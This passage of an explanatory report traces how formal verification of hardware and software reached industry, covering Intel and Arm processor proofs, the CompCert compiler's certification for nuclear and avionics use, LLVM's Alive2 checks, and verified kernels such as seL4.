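A more useful demonstration followed within about two years. Futurebus+ was an IEEE standard for connecting processors to memory. Each processor keeps copies of some memory in its own cache, and the standard's protocol must prevent any processor from using an outdated copy. The designers had started work in 1988 and checked the protocol only informally. Clarke and colleagues modeled it in about 2,300 lines of code for McMillan's model checker, SMV, and found several errors. In one of them, a processor could write to its copy while another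 kept using the old value. Their model was simplified and covered a single cache line, but its largest configuration had more than 10³⁰ states. Companies were planning to build hardware to this standard, so the errors would have mattered.

### The Pentium division bug

Intel's Pentium divided numbers much as people do long division, one digit at a time, looking up each digit in a table. Five entries in the table that should have contained 2 contained 0. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, for example, should give 1.33382, but the Pentium returned 1.33374. Intel estimated that about one random division in nine billion would go wrong, so a billion random tests would miss the fault about 89% of the time.

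Thomas Nicely, a mathematician, noticed the fault in 1994 while computing sums over prime numbers. Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed the accuracy. After a public outcry, it offered them to everyone and took a $475 million charge. Until then, a manager could reasonably have doubted that a proof about a divider was worth paying for. In *Formally Verifying Processor Security*, a blog post for the tool vendor Cadence, McLellan (2019) sums up the reaction of Intel's managers as "don't ever let this happen again" and dates Intel's first proofs about its floating-point unit to 1996.

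AMD moved even faster. Its K5 processor, a competitor to the Pentium, used a short microcode program for division. In the summer of 1995, J Moore and Matt Kaufmann worked with AMD's Tom Lynch for roughly two months to prove the program correct in ACL2, the successor to the prover that Hunt had used for the FM8501. They proved that for any two floating-point numbers the program accepts, with a non-zero divisor, the result is the exact quotient, rounded as the IEEE standard for floating-point arithmetic requires. The proof assumed that the hardware added and multiplied correctly, so it covered the program but not the gates. The K5 went on sale in 1996, so the lag to step 3 for Hunt's line of work was 11 years.

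Arithmetic also had an unusually good specification. The IEEE standard had defined correct division since 1985, and the definition fits in a sentence, whereas nobody had a comparable definition of a correct collision-avoidance advisory.

### How Intel replaced testing with proof

Intel extended its proofs over several generations of processors, as Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (2009), describe:

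| Processor | What Intel verified | How |
|---|---|---|
| Pentium Pro | Floating-point datapaths | One-off research project |
| Pentium 4 | Floating-point and other arithmetic datapaths | Inside the product organisation, with regular re-checks |
| Core 2 | Almost all datapaths in the execution engine | Proof and testing in one team, with less testing |
| Core i7 | Datapaths, control logic and stored state of the execution engine | Proof as the main method |

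The main technique is symbolic simulation, which puts variables on a circuit's input wires where an ordinary simulator would put zeros and ones. Each wire then carries a formula, stored as a BDD, so one run covers every input. For a circuit that computes the 8-bit absolute-value function, a single run would produce formulas for the output bits, and comparing them with the specification would show that the circuit fails only on −128. Most of Intel's operations were small enough for this. Multiplication and division were too large, partly because of the BDD growth that Bryant had proved, so the verifiers split them into stages.

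The execution engine, one of four large components in each Core i7 core, carries out more than 2,700 different microinstructions, the elementary steps that make up the processor's instructions. Simulation of the full chip ran at two or three clock cycles per second, so all the simulation done on a large server farm before manufacture covered no more than a few minutes of the finished processor's running time.

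Between five and eight people worked on the proofs at any time, for a total of about 20 person-years. Kaivola and colleagues considered this comparable to a normal testing team, perhaps slightly larger. They still simulated the early design and did some stress testing, but they dropped coverage-driven testing, the main method for the rest of the chip, in which engineers list interesting scenarios and run random inputs until nearly all of them have occurred. The proofs relied on assumptions about how the other components behave, which the team turned into automatic checks that ran during simulation of the full chip. Many of the assumptions needed correction.

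Three bugs in the execution engine reached the first manufactured chips, fewer than in any other component. Tests of the full chip caught two more that the proofs should have found. Three of these five misses came from wrong specifications, and two from proof work the team had not finished in time. In one case, the design and the specification had both inherited the same outdated behaviour from an earlier project, so they matched even though both were wrong. The comparison with other components is suggestive at best, because execution engines suit symbolic simulation particularly well and the team was assessing its own project.

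Kaivola and colleagues also explain convincingly why companies often see little return on proofs. If engineers test a design thoroughly before adding proofs, the tests find most of the bugs. A modest proof effort then finds nothing new, and a thorough one takes a lot of work to find a few rare bugs. Mixing the two on the same component doesn't save much testing either, because testers rely on encountering unlisted scenarios while they work through the listed ones. The savings come when proof replaces testing altogether, which is a large commitment. Intel could make it because it already had reusable code and worked-out strategies from a decade of earlier proofs.

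According to *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021), comprehensive formal verification of execution engines was standard in nearly all Intel Core projects of the previous two decades.

### Arm's cheaper version

Arm needed a method that would work for many processor designs without a large staff of proof experts. *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal* (Reid, Chen and colleagues, 2016) built on academic work from the 1990s, including a 1994 method by Burch and Dill, who also contributed to the 10²⁰ result.

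ISA-Formal starts with an empty processor pipeline, lets arbitrary instructions run for a number of cycles, and then checks whether one more instruction does what Arm's architecture manual requires. The manual for the larger processors is over 2,500 pages long, so Reid and colleagues wrote a tool that translates it into input for commercial model checkers. For each new processor, engineers only had to write the code that connects the design to the manual, usually around 2,500 lines.

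ISA-Formal found bugs in all eight processors it was used on, across three trials and five production projects. In one trial, the model checker took two minutes to find a bug triggered by a specific pattern of at least five instructions. One instruction could read its input from the wrong place if an earlier conditional instruction had not taken effect. Test engineers would have had to try such patterns separately for every processor design. Junior engineers did most of the work in the trials, under expert supervision.

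However, Arm's checks were bounded, meaning they covered instruction sequences only up to a certain length, and Reid and colleagues note that a proof for all sequences would need further work. Arm also used other methods for the floating-point units and the memory system. Arm's version of the technique was therefore weaker than the academic one, and came about two decades later.

### How many chip projects use formal methods?

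The most useful adoption figures come from a survey that Wilson Research Group runs every two years for Siemens, which sells verification tools. In 2022, 35% of chip designs used formal property checking, according to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*. In this method, engineers state what must be true of a design and a tool tries to prove it. Automatic formal checks, which look for standard problems such as deadlocks, had reached 32%. Many projects probably use both, so adding the two figures would count those projects twice. These seem to be the newest exact shares publicly available. Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes adoption as growing, but its summary gives no percentage.

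Adoption has grown fairly slowly. Siemens' *Part 9*, a post on the 2022 survey, reports that the use of property checking has grown 4.2% a year since 2012, which implies a share of about 23% in 2012. Adoption is higher for designs with more than ten million gates.

According to Siemens' *Part 11*, a post on the 2012 survey, people in the industry often misunderstand the term "formal verification" because vendors in the mid-1990s sold equivalence checkers under that name. These tools prove that two versions of a circuit, such as the designer's code and the gates produced from it, compute the same thing. Equivalence checks are probably the most widely used hardware proofs. They also avoid much of the difficulty of writing a specification, because one version serves as the specification for the other.

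The survey counts projects that use formal methods at all, not how much of their verification is formal. Murphy's *An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification* (2024) attributes about half of reported use to ready-made checks. It draws on a discussion with the head of Axiomise, a company that sells formal verification services and would benefit if the other half grew. There is no good industry-wide figure for how verification is split between formal methods and simulation, but simulation clearly still accounts for most of it. In 2026, SemiWiki recommended formal methods for the critical components of large designs and simulation for the rest. Arm did much the same with its Cortex-A77. Agrawal's *Formal verification of Macro-op cache for Arm Cortex-A77, and its successor CPU* describes formal checks on one new block alongside the existing methods. Even Intel's Core i7 project replaced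 testing in only one of the core's four main components.

### Why whole-processor proofs stayed rare

A complete proof of a commercial processor, in the style of the FM8501, never became normal practice. *Microcode Verification* (2014), published 29 years after Hunt's proof, describes how engineers connected ACL2 proofs about a processor's hardware with proofs about its microcode. They believed nobody had done this before on such a complex design, but they proved theorems about only selected parts of the microcode. Ploix (2026), of the non-profit chip developer lowRISC, presented work to extend ISA-Formal to full proofs for an open-source processor.

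Size is one reason. Another is that researchers building early demonstrations could choose a design that suited the prover, as Hunt did, while product teams can't. Kaivola and colleagues write that formal verification at Intel often had little influence on the design, and that circuit designers optimised their code until it was "almost wrong". Product designs also change constantly. Intel re-ran representative proofs every night and all of them every week, which is practical only if the proofs are mostly automated. Reid and colleagues add that most errors appear when engineers turn a high-level design into detailed circuit code and then optimise it. A proof about the high-level design misses those errors.

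### Flaws outside the specification

Proofs did not prevent Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attacks that researchers disclosed in 2018. Modern processors guess which instructions will come next and start on them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work may have loaded data into a cache. An attacker can then work out secret data by timing memory accesses. According to McLellan, the problem had been in plain view for 20 years.

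A processor could pass all of Arm's checks and still leak secrets through timing, which is a serious objection to any claim that a verified chip is secure. The checks compare the final state of the processor's registers and memory with the architecture manual, and in a Spectre attack that state can be exactly what the manual requires. Semiconductor Engineering's *How can formal verification help?* presents formal verification as the only way to prove that bugs are absent, and lists Meltdown and the Pentium bug together as unacceptable failures. The two are quite different, because the Pentium gave wrong answers, which violated an existing specification.

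The objection is weaker against the methods themselves. After the attacks, Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) used Intel's existing symbolic simulation to look for places where data might leak from the execution engine. In their conference slides, they reported "previously unknown potential data leakages". Intel had used symbolic simulation for about two decades by then, so the delay probably came from not knowing which property to check. The 2021 analysis did not cover the caches that Spectre exploits, which belong to a different component.

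Chip projects as a whole have also not become more reliable. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents on chip projects reported that their first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) counts 320 chip respondents, many working on processors and AI accelerators, and warns against attributing the results to a single cause. The decline therefore doesn't show whether formal methods work on the blocks where engineers use them. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) attributes more of the risk to interactions between hardware, firmware, power and workloads, which can make a product fail even when every formal property has passed.

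## How did a verified compiler reach nuclear plants and airliners?

Compilers suit formal verification unusually well because the source program is also the specification for the compiled program. CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria began in 2005, has a machine-checked proof that it translates programs correctly. It reached emergency generators for nuclear plants in 2017, and in early 2026 it became the first compiler to earn certification credit for critical avionics software. Its industrial users wanted faster code at least as much as correct code, because they had been turning off the optimiser in their ordinary compilers. No mainstream compiler has a full correctness proof, although developers of one now check many individual optimisations with an SMT solver.

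### Miscompilation

A compiler translates source code, written in a language such as C, into the machine code that a processor runs. It also optimises the code, for example by removing needless calculations. In a miscompilation, the source program is correct and the compiler reports no problem, but the machine code does something else. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from the version of GCC, a widely used free compiler, that shipped with Ubuntu Linux 8.04. That version compiled a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255 into machine code that returned true.

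Most proofs about software cover only the source code, so if the compiler translates that code incorrectly, the compiled program may not have the properties that were proved. Yang and colleagues name the seL4 kernel and Airbus's flight-control software as verified programs that face this risk.

### What CompCert's proof covers

CompCert's theorem concerns a program's observable behaviour: whether it finishes, crashes or runs forever, and which inputs and outputs it performs in which order. The machine code can't simply have the same behaviours as the source, because C leaves some choices to the compiler. If a program adds the results of two functions that each print a letter, C allows either function to run first. Certain errors, such as writing to the third element of a two-element array, are "undefined behaviour", which means C allows anything to happen afterwards.

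*CompCert* (Leroy, Blazy and colleagues, 2016) states the theorem for cases where the compiler produces machine code without reporting an error. Every observable behaviour of that code is then either one that the source program allows or an improvement on one, in which something more definite replaces undefined behaviour.

A compiler that satisfies the theorem preserves a program's bugs along with the rest of its behavior. The 8-bit absolute-value function from the first section returns −128 for −128, so correctly compiled code must too. The theorem also doesn't cover speed, and a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. These two gaps matter little in practice, because users notice slow code and rejected programs immediately.

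### The proof for one optimisation

Constant propagation replaces calculations whose result the compiler can work out in advance. Take this function:

```
int f(int a) {
    int x = 4;
    int y = x + 3;
    return a + y;
}
```

An analysis first records what it knows about each variable at each point, here that x is 4 and then that y is 7. The optimiser uses this record to replace `x + 3` with `7`. The proof that this is safe has to work for every program, and it runs the original and the optimised program side by side:

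1. Define when the two programs are in matching states. They must be at the same point with the same values in their variables and memory, and those values must agree with the analysis.
2. Show that the programs start in matching states.
3. Show that one step from matching states leads to matching states. At the second line, the original adds 3 to x. The analysis recorded x as 4 and the state agrees with it, so the result is 7. The optimised program stores 7 directly, so the states still match. Instructions that the optimiser left alone do the same thing in both programs.
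4. Conclude by induction that the two programs stay matched for as long as they run, and so perform the same inputs and outputs.

Suppose we insert `if (a > 0) x = 5;` after the first line. Now x can be 4 or 5, and a correct analysis records that range. An analysis that missed the branch would still record 4, and the optimised function would return 8 for a = 1 instead of 9. The proof would fail, because x can be 5 and the record doesn't allow for that. The failed proof would alert the developer to the missed branch, which the developer of an ordinary compiler would have to think of or catch with a test that triggers it.

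CompCert's 20 passes take the program through 11 intermediate languages. Its developers proved 15 simulations of this kind separately and chained them together. According to Leroy and colleagues, the whole proof took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of Rocq.

### The unproved parts

Leroy and colleagues list three things that the proof relies on but doesn't establish. The first is the accuracy of the formal descriptions of C and the processor's assembly language. The second is most of the translation from C text to CompCert's internal form, although the parser itself has a proof. The third is assembling and linking, for which CompCert uses third-party tools. At the highest levels of assurance, users may also have to justify the tools that turn the Rocq development into a running compiler.

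CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of the functional language ML, closes more of these gaps. Its proof covers compilation from source text to machine code, and its developers compiled the compiler with itself inside a proof assistant. Despite this stronger proof, CakeML has had less industrial use than CompCert and remains mainly a research system, probably because engineers write safety-critical software in C, not ML.

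### Random programs against eleven compilers

Yang and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each of which prints a checksum of its variables. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the others', that compiler was probably wrong. This works only if each program has a single correct result, so Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 cases where C leaves a choice to the compiler.

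"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to more than 325 bug reports to the developers of 11 compilers, including 202 for LLVM and 79 for GCC. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and produced wrong code for others without warning. Twenty-three of the LLVM and GCC bugs appeared even with the optimiser switched off.

CompCert had bugs too, but in different places:

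- Six miscompilations came from the unproved front end. In one, CompCert treated a comparison of signed numbers as unsigned, so a function that should always return 1 returned 0.
- Two further bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the size limit on one field of an instruction. CompCert produced numbers too large for the field, and the assembler rejected them.
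- A handful of other bugs made the compiler crash.

The researchers found no bugs in CompCert's optimisation passes, where the other compilers had many. By early 2011 they had tested CompCert for about six CPU-years, and its development version was the only compiler in which they could no longer find a miscompilation using Csmith. This is good evidence that the proof worked, though Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or dynamic memory. Partly in response to the front-end bugs, Leroy extended the proof to cover C's implicit conversions between number types.

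### Why Airbus and MTU were interested

Airbus engineers specify flight-control software as diagrams built from a fixed library of symbols, and a generator turns the diagrams into C. *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* (Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, 2012) explains why Airbus compiled the C without optimisation. With the optimiser off, each symbol always becomes the same pattern of machine code, so engineers can verify each pattern once. An optimiser would mix the code of neighbouring symbols, and engineers would have to examine the machine code for thousands of diagrams instead.

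Bedin França and colleagues used CompCert to compile about 3,600 files, equivalent to a whole flight-control program. The worst-case execution time, which determines whether a task meets its deadline, was on average 10.6% lower than for the unoptimised code, which they considered significant for flight-control software. The work was still an evaluation, and they had not settled how the aviation standard would treat a tool like CompCert.

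The first nuclear user was MTU, a German maker of diesel engines. Its engines drive the generators that supply a nuclear plant's control and cooling systems when the grid fails, and a digital control unit keeps each engine at the right speed or at a standstill. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) report in *CompCert* that replacing the old compiler reduced the control unit's total processor load by about 28%. That figure compares calculated upper limits on execution time. MTU had also run the old compiler with all optimisation off, for the same kind of reason as Airbus.

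Leroy and colleagues found that on PowerPC and ARM processors, CompCert's code ran about 10% slower than GCC's at the lowest level of optimisation and 20% slower at the highest. The proof was still valuable to MTU because it made moderate optimisation acceptable, and MTU would otherwise have used none.

New bugs also kept turning up in MTU's old compiler, and MTU had to evaluate each one and sometimes change the code. Once the supplier stopped supporting that version, MTU could either pay for further bug checks or qualify a newer version at considerable cost.

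### From the proof to a product

| Year | Event | Deployment step |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Project starts | – |
| 2008 | First public release | 1 |
| 2012 | Airbus evaluation | 2 |
| 2014 | The company AbsInt agrees to sell and support CompCert | – |
| 2017 | MTU qualifies CompCert under the nuclear standard IEC 60880 | 3 |
| 2026 | First certification credit in avionics | 4 |

Leroy published the first proof, for the back half of the compiler, in 2006. CompCert reached step 3 after 11 years and step 4, in avionics, after 20. Kästner and colleagues also mention certification credits in the nuclear case, so on a more generous reading CompCert had already reached step 4 in 2017.

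Much of the work in those years had little to do with the central theorem. According to the CompCert project's news page, the developers added support for 32-bit x86 processors in 2010, full 64-bit support in 2017, and RISC-V later that year. Leroy and colleagues call debugging a prerequisite for industrial use, but early versions gave debuggers very little information about the compiled program. CompCert began producing complete debugging data for PowerPC in December 2015 and for ARM and x86 in 2016.

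Customers also needed a vendor to support the compiler. AbsInt, a German company that sells analysis tools for safety-critical software, provides commercial licences, support and maintenance for CompCert. It also built Valex, which checks the output of the assembler and linker, the steps that CompCert's proof doesn't cover, by comparing the finished executable with the assembly code that CompCert produced. In 2018, AbsInt announced that it would add a conventional compiler test suite to its qualification kit, the package of evidence that customers show to certifiers.

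MTU tested the preprocessor with a test suite, relied on the proof for compilation, and used Valex to check assembling and linking. Because the theorem guarantees little about programs with undefined behaviour, MTU also ran Astrée, an abstract-interpretation tool also used by Airbus, to show that its code had none. Kästner and colleagues describe the formal proof as one part of a strategy that also required a structured development process and a good record of user experience.

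### How aviation standards turn a proof into fewer tests

DO-178C and its supplement DO-333 let proofs replace certain tests of airborne software, and a companion document, DO-330, covers the tools that developers use. For the most critical software, level A, developers must show that the executable code meets its requirements, normally by running tests on it. A proof about the C source can replace some of those tests only if the developers also show that compilation preserves the proved property.

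CompCert supplies the missing link:

1. Engineers prove that the C code meets a detailed requirement, such as returning the correct value for every permitted input.
2. CompCert's theorem carries that result over to the assembly code.
3. A further check, such as the one Valex performs, covers assembling and linking.
4. If the certification authority accepts this chain, the developers can drop the tests that would have shown the same thing on the executable code.

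The authority also has to trust the tools. DO-330 sets five levels of qualification, depending on the harm a tool could do. A tool that could insert an error into level A software must meet the strictest level, while a verification tool that could only miss an error needs the fourth or fifth (Leroy, 2014, lecture). A compiler can insert errors, but developers usually avoid qualifying it by treating it as untrusted and checking its output, which accounts for much of the testing.

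AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) announced that CompCert had qualified for a computer in the ATR 42 and 72, two regional turboprop airliners. According to AbsInt, source-level proofs can now replace certain tests of the executable code, even when the compiler optimises. The CompCert project calls the qualification "a huge effort" and credits Airbus with guidance. AbsInt sells CompCert, so it has an interest in the result, and it doesn't say how much testing was saved.

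### Framatome's reactor-protection toolchain

Framatome, a French nuclear company, uses CompCert in the toolchain for TELEPERM XS, its platform for digital safety systems in nuclear plants. Engineers draw a diagram of connected function blocks, and the toolchain automatically translates it into C and then into machine code. *Certified Translation in TXS Core* (Kreckel and Bérard) describes how Framatome checks both stages. A separately written program compares the generated C with the diagram, block by block and signal by signal. CompCert has compiled the C into machine code since version 4.5.

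The generated C often contains thousands of simple copying instructions in a row, and the system repeats them about every 50 milliseconds. For this pattern, CompCert's code was about twice as large as GCC's and took about twice as long to run. Bérard added an optimisation that merges copies between neighbouring memory addresses, and proved it correct in Rocq. In tests with code and hardware from a reactor-protection system, the affected sections shrank by a factor of 1.9 and ran 1.9 times faster, matching GCC. The change also replaced some unproved code with a simpler, proved translation.

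This work, in an extended version of CompCert, was unfinished, but it shows that developers can close a specific performance gap without giving up the proof. The work required a specialist in verified compilation and a customer with one very regular kind of program.

### What mainstream compilers adopted instead

LLVM is the basis of compilers for C, C++, Rust, Swift and other languages. In *Alive2* (2021), Lopes, Lee and colleagues considered it impractical to prove LLVM's roughly 2.6 million lines of C++ correct. Their tool checks individual translations instead. It takes a function before and after optimisation and uses an SMT solver to search for an input on which the new version does something the old version doesn't allow. Checking individual translations is a much older idea, which *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) traces to Pnueli and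 colleagues, who checked the output of one translator into C, and to Necula, who applied the idea to GCC.

Running Alive2 on LLVM's own tests led Lopes and colleagues to report 47 new bugs. Some came from disagreement about what LLVM's internal language means. One instruction had at least five possible meanings in a corner case, and different parts of the compiler relied on different ones. A full proof of LLVM would have had no agreed specification to start from. The team raised such cases with LLVM's developers and contributed to eight corrections to the language's reference document.

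LLVM's *InstCombine contributor guide* now asks everyone who proposes a new rule for InstCombine, one of LLVM's main optimisation passes, to include an Alive2 proof. In the guide's example, the optimiser replaces the test "x divided by c is less than x" with "x is greater than 0". The rule can be proved for c = 123, but it fails for c = 1, because if x is 5, the first test is false and the second is true. Contributors therefore have to prove the general rule, with the precondition that c is not 1.

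These proofs establish much less than CompCert's. They cover the rule but not the C++ code that applies it. The guide recommends small numbers, such as 8-bit integers, to keep the solver fast, and a rule that holds for 8 bits may not hold for 64. Alive2 also checks loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions. In the database program SQLite, LLVM's optimiser changed about 12,200 functions or versions of functions. Alive2 proved 2,314 of the changes correct and found 38 violations, but about 2,100 checks timed out and more than 7,500 involved features it didn't support. Those figures are from 2021, and Alive2 has improved since.

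AI may remove some of these limits. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes proofs and counterexamples and the proof assistant Lean checks them. The system settled 147 of 148 proposed optimisations, including rules for numbers of any size and a restricted class of loops. Alive2's method suits rules with fixed number sizes and no loops, and it confirmed 20 of the 30 correct rules of that kind. The new system still does not check the compiler that applies the rules.

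Alive2 has arguably reached step 4 on the deployment scale, default practice, but only in one part of one compiler. Industry clearly adopted a weaker version of the technique here, but that version may well have prevented more miscompilations than CompCert has, because LLVM has far more users.

### Why CompCert stayed in a niche

Speed is the most obvious obstacle. Code compiled with CompCert runs 10–20% slower than code compiled with GCC, which is expensive for a company that runs large data centres. The gap is wider for heavy matrix calculations because CompCert lacks aggressive loop optimisations. MTU and Airbus didn't face this slowdown because their ordinary compilers didn't optimise.

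Language coverage also limits the market. CompCert compiles only C, and its proof covers only programs without parallel threads. MTU's coding rules already banned unions and bit fields and mostly limited programs to integer arithmetic, so switching to CompCert required only one language-related change to its C source. A browser or a game, typically written in C++ with many threads, couldn't switch.

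How often mainstream compilers change may be the hardest obstacle to remove. Hundreds of people contribute to LLVM, and if it were fully verified, each change to an optimisation would require a change to the proof. Safety-critical customers prefer a compiler that hardly changes, because they have to qualify each new version. Most other users can live with occasional bugs as long as they are fixed quickly. When Yang and colleagues reported bugs in LLVM, its developers usually fixed them within a week, and often within hours.

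## What became of verified kernels, cryptography, railway and flight software?

Verified cryptographic code reached web browsers within a year or two of the research, and driverless metro trains in Paris have run on formally verified software since 1998. The seL4 kernel took 15 years to reach a mass-produced car, and several verified research systems were never used outside the laboratory. Airbus, Microsoft and Amazon got useful results without proving full correctness, either by ruling out one class of error or by checking a design and leaving the code to ordinary testing.

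| Case | Result | Size and effort | First use in a product or service | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | C code of a kernel matches its specification | 8,700 lines of C, about 20 person-years of proof | By 2024, in a car | 3 |
| Hyper-V | Parts of a hypervisor meet their annotations | 105,000 lines, 1.5 person-years | None that relied on the proof | 2 |
| IronFleet | Two distributed systems are correct | About 5,000 lines, 3.7 person-years | None | 1 |
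| FSCQ | A file system keeps its data through crashes | Research prototype | None | 1 |
| ExpressOS | Seven security properties of a phone kernel | Annotations of about 2.8% of the code | None | 1 |
| HACL* | Cryptographic functions are correct | 31,000 lines, under 1 person-year | 2017, in Firefox | 3 |
| Fiat-Crypto | Arithmetic for cryptography is correct | Generated code | 2018, in BoringSSL | 3 |
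| s2n | Critical parts of a security library are correct | 700 lines, over 3 person-years | By 2017, in Amazon's cloud | 3 |
| B method | Train-control code matches its specification | 115,000 lines of B for Line 14 | 1998, on the Paris metro | 4 |
| Astrée | Flight software has no run-time errors | 132,000 lines of C | 2007, in the Airbus A380 | 3 |
| SLAM | Drivers follow the rules of Windows | Automatic, one driver at a time | 2006, in Microsoft's driver kit | 4 |
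| TLA+ | Designs of cloud services have no errors in small instances | Two to three weeks to learn | From 2011, at Amazon | 3 |

### The seL4 proof

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a bug in it can undermine every program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which stays small by handling only essentials such as memory, threads and messages, and leaving drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. In July 2009, its developers in Australia finished a proof in Isabelle that the C code does only what its specification allows.

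Klein (2009) describes a proof in two stages. The first connects an abstract specification of each system call with a detailed design, and the second connects that design with the C code. Both use the same kind of side-by-side argument as CompCert's proofs. Most of the work in the first stage went into more than 150 invariants, facts that must hold before and after every call. One invariant is that every reference the kernel might use leads to an object of the expected type, which is hard to prove for the operations that delete objects.

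According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C and was 200,000 lines long. It took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. Nine of the 20 went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and Gerwin Klein, who led the verification, expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years. Student projects and a port to another processor revealed 16 defects in the C code before the main verification work began, and the verification revealed another 144.

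In 2009, seL4's proof also assumed that the compiler was correct. Later proofs removed that assumption for one ARM architecture and showed that a program can't read or change another program's data without permission, although they don't cover leaks through timing. Huang and colleagues put the total effort at 31.2 person-years. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report that the team kept the proof up to date as the kernel changed over almost a decade.

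### A helicopter under attack

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded the best-known trial of seL4. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme used several vehicles, including the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013, a red team of professional hackers broke into the original system. They could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

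Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer, which handles the camera and the link to the ground station, with tools from the research teams:

1. They moved the existing Linux software into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This step alone added no security.
2. They split the software into several virtual machines with narrow channels between them.
3. They rewrote the communication, encryption and mission-management code as separate programs that run directly on seL4, in a language that rules out memory errors. The camera software stayed on Linux.
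4. They worked out what an attacker in control of one part could do to the others.

Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* reports a successful flight with seL4 on the mission computer in July 2015. In February 2017, the red team attacked the helicopter in mid-air, with a safety pilot on board. The team had all the source code and full control of the camera's Linux system, but they couldn't break out of that system, and the helicopter flew on safely.

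The trial is unusually good evidence because a professional red team had already beaten the earlier version. But it doesn't show how much the proof contributed, because Boeing had changed the architecture as well as the kernel, and an unverified kernel with the same partitions might also have withstood the attack. According to Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, the red team installed its code in the partition for non-critical software, which seL4 was meant to contain. The argument linking the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole helicopter also remained informal. HACMS reached step 2 because Boeing tried the kernel on its own aircraft, but only in research flights.

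### seL4 in products

The Chinese carmaker NIO started building on seL4 in 2021 with two or three people. The team grew to about 40, and its operating system went into mass production in the ONVO L60 in September 2024 (Qu, 2024, *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles*). The system controls vehicle body functions such as doors and lights. The team had to build much of what a microkernel leaves out, including file and network services and the interfaces that ordinary programs expect, and seL4's proof covers none of this. Qu lists safety certification of the core services as future work, so seL4 has reached step 3 but not step 4.

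The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* also lists a voice system that air-traffic controllers use to talk to pilots, and Kry10's operating system for connected devices. Some of these products may have shipped before NIO's car, so 15 years is an upper limit for the lag to step 3. The list is probably incomplete, because some customers keep their use of seL4 secret. Andronick (2024) announced that Apple had joined the foundation, but membership isn't evidence that Apple has a product that uses seL4.

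Certification has been a particular obstacle. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) describe a deadlock in which companies won't invest without a market, the market won't grow unless regulators require verification, and regulators won't require it until the tools mature. But a draft European cybersecurity standard for operating systems now includes formal verification. Earlier drafts would still have required makers of a verified kernel to supply weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors.

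In July 2026, the seL4 Foundation fixed a critical flaw that affected verified versions of the kernel for 32-bit ARM processors. A program with sufficient privileges could crash the system by requesting cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped (*seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release*, 2026). The proof assumed that cache operations were correct, and Klein wrote in 2009 that the team relied on testing for them. A later release fixed more problems outside the proofs, some of which the AI company Anthropic had reported (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 News*).

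### Hyper-V, IronFleet and FSCQ

Microsoft tried to verify Hyper-V, a much larger program than seL4. The company's VCC tool takes C code that programmers have annotated with conditions for each function and tries to prove automatically that the code meets them, even when several threads run at once (Cohen, Dahlweid and colleagues, 2009, *VCC*). Hyper-V was one of two applications that drove the tool's development, according to *Verifying the Microsoft Hyper-V Hypervisor with VCC* (Leinenbach and Santen, 2009).

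Schulte (2008) puts Hyper-V's core at 50,000 lines of C, while Huang and colleagues list 105,000 lines for the system and 1.5 person-years of effort. That is about a hundredth of the effort per line that went into the seL4-specific proof. Better automation could explain some of the difference, but the verifiers probably covered only part of the code. Alkassar, writing about a much smaller hypervisor from the same project, says only that the verification of Hyper-V "is being attempted". Microsoft doesn't seem to have published a complete proof.

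IronFleet, which Microsoft Research published in 2015, contains two distributed systems. One keeps a service running when some of its servers fail, and the other spreads stored data over several servers. The developers proved that the code follows the protocols and that the systems eventually answer every request, assuming the network eventually delivers messages. The proof took roughly 40,000 lines for 5,000 lines of code. IronFleet was one of the three prototypes in which Fonseca and colleagues found bugs, all of them outside the proved protocols.

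Companies that needed a system like IronFleet already had one, and much of their other software was connected to it. Replacing it would have meant moving live data to a research prototype, which probably explains the lack of uptake better than any weakness in the proof. Amazon did later use the technique. It used Dafny, the language IronFleet was written in, to rewrite the component that decides whether to allow a request to its cloud.

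FSCQ, a file system from MIT, also dates from 2015. Its developers proved in Rocq that it recovers correctly from a crash at any moment, including a second crash during recovery. It was slower than existing Linux file systems. In 2018, other researchers found that a bug in the unproved code connecting FSCQ's Haskell program to C could lose data after a crash. Like IronFleet, FSCQ stayed at step 1. So did ExpressOS, which fitted badly with existing code.

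### Why verified cryptography spread quickly

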